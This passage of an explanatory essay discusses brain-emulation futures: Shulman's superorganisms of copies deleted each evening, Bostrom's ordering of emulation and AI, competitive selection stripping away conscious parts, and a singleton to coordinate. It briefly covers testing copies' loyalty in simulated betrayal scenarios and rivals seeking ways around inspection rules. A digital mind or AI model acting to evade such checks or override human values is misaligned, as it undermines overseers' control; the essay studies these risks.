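He guesses that the age of em might last only a year or two, although ems running a thousand times faster than people would experience it as a thousand years or more. Something else would then replace it, perhaps AI that no longer resembled a brain.

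### Shulman on copies that act as one

Competition could also change how ems live without altering their brains. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman considered groups of copies that share the same aims. He called these groups superorganisms because their members would sacrifice themselves for the group, much as worker bees do for a hive.

Suppose an em works eight hours of every 24 that it experiences and spends the rest sleeping, eating simulated meals and seeing friends. Its employer pays for 24 hours of computing to get eight hours of work. If the employer instead saves the em's state after a good night's sleep, starts a new copy from it each morning and deletes that copy after eight hours, all the computing goes into work, and the cost per hour of work falls by two thirds. Each copy's learning is lost when it is deleted, so this suits routine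 tasks better than research.

Most people would refuse to be deleted every evening. Some might accept if they regarded the other copies as themselves, because losing a day would then be more like forgetting an afternoon than dying. Employers would copy those people more than others. Shulman concluded that competition favours groups of such copies, and that their size and discipline would help them override other people's values.

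This weakens Hanson's reassurance, because every worker in such a group would have an unaltered human brain, but none would live long enough to make a friend or raise a child. A rule that protected only the brain's design would not prevent this.

### Bostrom on which comes first

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted that research on brain emulation would produce emulated people before neuromorphic AI, which uses methods learned from the brain. Researchers who learn how the brain recognises objects or stores memories can build those methods into AI without a complete scan or an accurate model of a particular person, so they are likely to finish sooner. Bostrom thinks neuromorphic AI might be more dangerous than either emulated people or AI that engineers design from clear principles. It could lack the motives of a human being and also be harder to understand than the designed AI.

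If emulations came first, Bostrom expected a second transition, from emulations to AI that isn't copied from the brain. Fast emulated researchers would probably speed up work on this kind of AI, and without the brain's constraints it would eventually outperform them. The world would then have to survive two dangerous transitions.

Developing emulations first could still be the better route if emulated people managed the later move to AI well. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and the move to emulations carries a 10% risk. Emulation first is then safer overall only if the later move to AI carries a risk below about 22%, because 1 − 0.9 × 0.78 is roughly 0.3. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.

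Events since then have mostly contradicted the order of arrival Hanson predicted. By 2026 language models were writing most of Anthropic's new code, while the most advanced whole-brain models were of insects. These language models draw little on brain scans, so Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI hasn't come true so far. If emulated people ever arrive, they will probably have to compete with artificial minds from the start.

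### Minds that hand over their parts

Bostrom had already asked where unlimited competition between digital minds might end. His essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a possible outcome, which he doesn't claim is certain:

1. Minds have become software that people can copy, edit and combine.
2. A mind can hand over one of its functions, such as arithmetic or planning, to a specialised module that does it better or more cheaply.
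3. Minds that do this accomplish more with the same resources, so they multiply faster than minds that do everything themselves.
4. The same thing happens to one function after another. Nothing guarantees that the most efficient arrangement will contain any part that is conscious or enjoys its life.
5. In the end, there may be a rich and technically brilliant economy in which nobody is left to benefit.
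6. A mind that refuses to take part can't prevent this, because it only loses ground to the others. Someone has to control the competition itself.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the result to a Disneyland without children. The argument resembles Hendrycks's account of natural selection among AI systems, but in this one selection acts on the parts of a mind as well as whole systems.

For the sixth step, Bostrom proposes a "singleton", a single top-level authority that can solve major coordination problems. It could be a world government or a treaty organisation with enough power to enforce its rules. It would change which minds prosper, for example by taxing those that cannot enjoy anything and subsidising the rest.

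### Does efficiency favour dropping the human parts?

The third step holds only if the human parts are a net disadvantage, and some of them are useful. Curiosity makes people investigate things nobody asked them about. Boredom stops them from repeating a method that isn't working, and pride in a job can make them careful when nobody is watching. A module that replaced any of these would have to do the same work, and it might also have something like the feeling, though philosophers disagree about whether it would.

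Bostrom also considers whether human traits might survive in a digital economy because people partly use humour, art and conversation to show how able they are. But he points out that digital minds could demonstrate their abilities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them.

Dividing a mind into modules also takes effort, because someone has to find where one function ends and another begins, then make the new module work with everything around it. Hanson's view of the brain as a tangle suggests that this would be slow for emulations. That difficulty would not protect emulations from competition with artificial minds, whose builders can leave out the human parts from the beginning.

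Even a small cost can matter if growth is fast. Suppose whole minds and stripped-down ones begin with equal resources, and the stripped-down ones double theirs every month, roughly the pace Hanson suggests for an em economy. If a fraction f of each whole mind's resources goes to parts that contribute nothing to growth, whole minds grow at 1 − f times the rate of the others. After n months their share of all resources is 1/(1 + 2^(nf)):

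| Cost of the human parts | Share after 1 year | Share after 2 years | Share after about 4 years (50 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| 10% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 30% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.003% |

At 1%, whole minds could last a long time, and other differences between competitors would probably matter more. At 30%, whole minds would almost disappear from the economy within two years. No economy could double 50 times without hitting physical limits, so the last column is exaggerated, but the rows would be in the same order at slower growth.

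Bostrom himself distinguishes a shrinking share of resources from extinction. With a 10% cost, whole minds would still double their resources more than 21 times in the first two years, and would end up far richer than at the start as long as their competitors respected their property. They would be in more danger once growth slowed and their competitors could expand only by taking what whole minds owned.

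The argument shows a danger that depends mainly on f, which nobody can estimate for minds that don't exist yet. Chess and coding suggest that f tends to rise as the alternatives improve.

### Could early emulations bind later rivals?

Shulman noted that superorganisms could help with coordination as well as threaten it. Copies of one person may find it easier to trust one another than strangers do. They can also test a copy's loyalty by putting it in a simulated situation where it would gain from betrayal. For example, two governments might jointly choose a person they both trust and let copies of her inspect their data centres.

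Fast emulations would also have plenty of time to negotiate. At a thousand times human speed, a week feels like 19 years. But inspecting buildings and replacing equipment would still take weeks of real time, and a rival with equally fast emulations would have just as long to look for ways around the rules.

The tax might not have to be large. In the example with a 10% cost, taking about a tenth of the stripped-down minds' investment funds would slow their growth to the same rate as that of whole minds. Deciding who owed the tax would be much harder, since nobody has a test for whether a piece of software enjoys its life.

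A more practical rule might favour any mind scanned from a person and changed by no more than a set amount. Inspectors could compare the software with the original scan. But the rule would also have to cover working conditions, or it would protect the practice Shulman describes, in which workers are deleted every evening. The rule would also disadvantage any artificial mind that really enjoyed its life.

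The early emulations could set such rules for everyone only if they were more powerful than their rivals or controlled something their rivals needed, such as the supply of advanced chips. They might manage that in Hanson's scenario, where emulations come first. If another kind of powerful AI comes first, as now seems more likely, the people or systems that control it will set the rules, and emulations will have to rely on them for protection.
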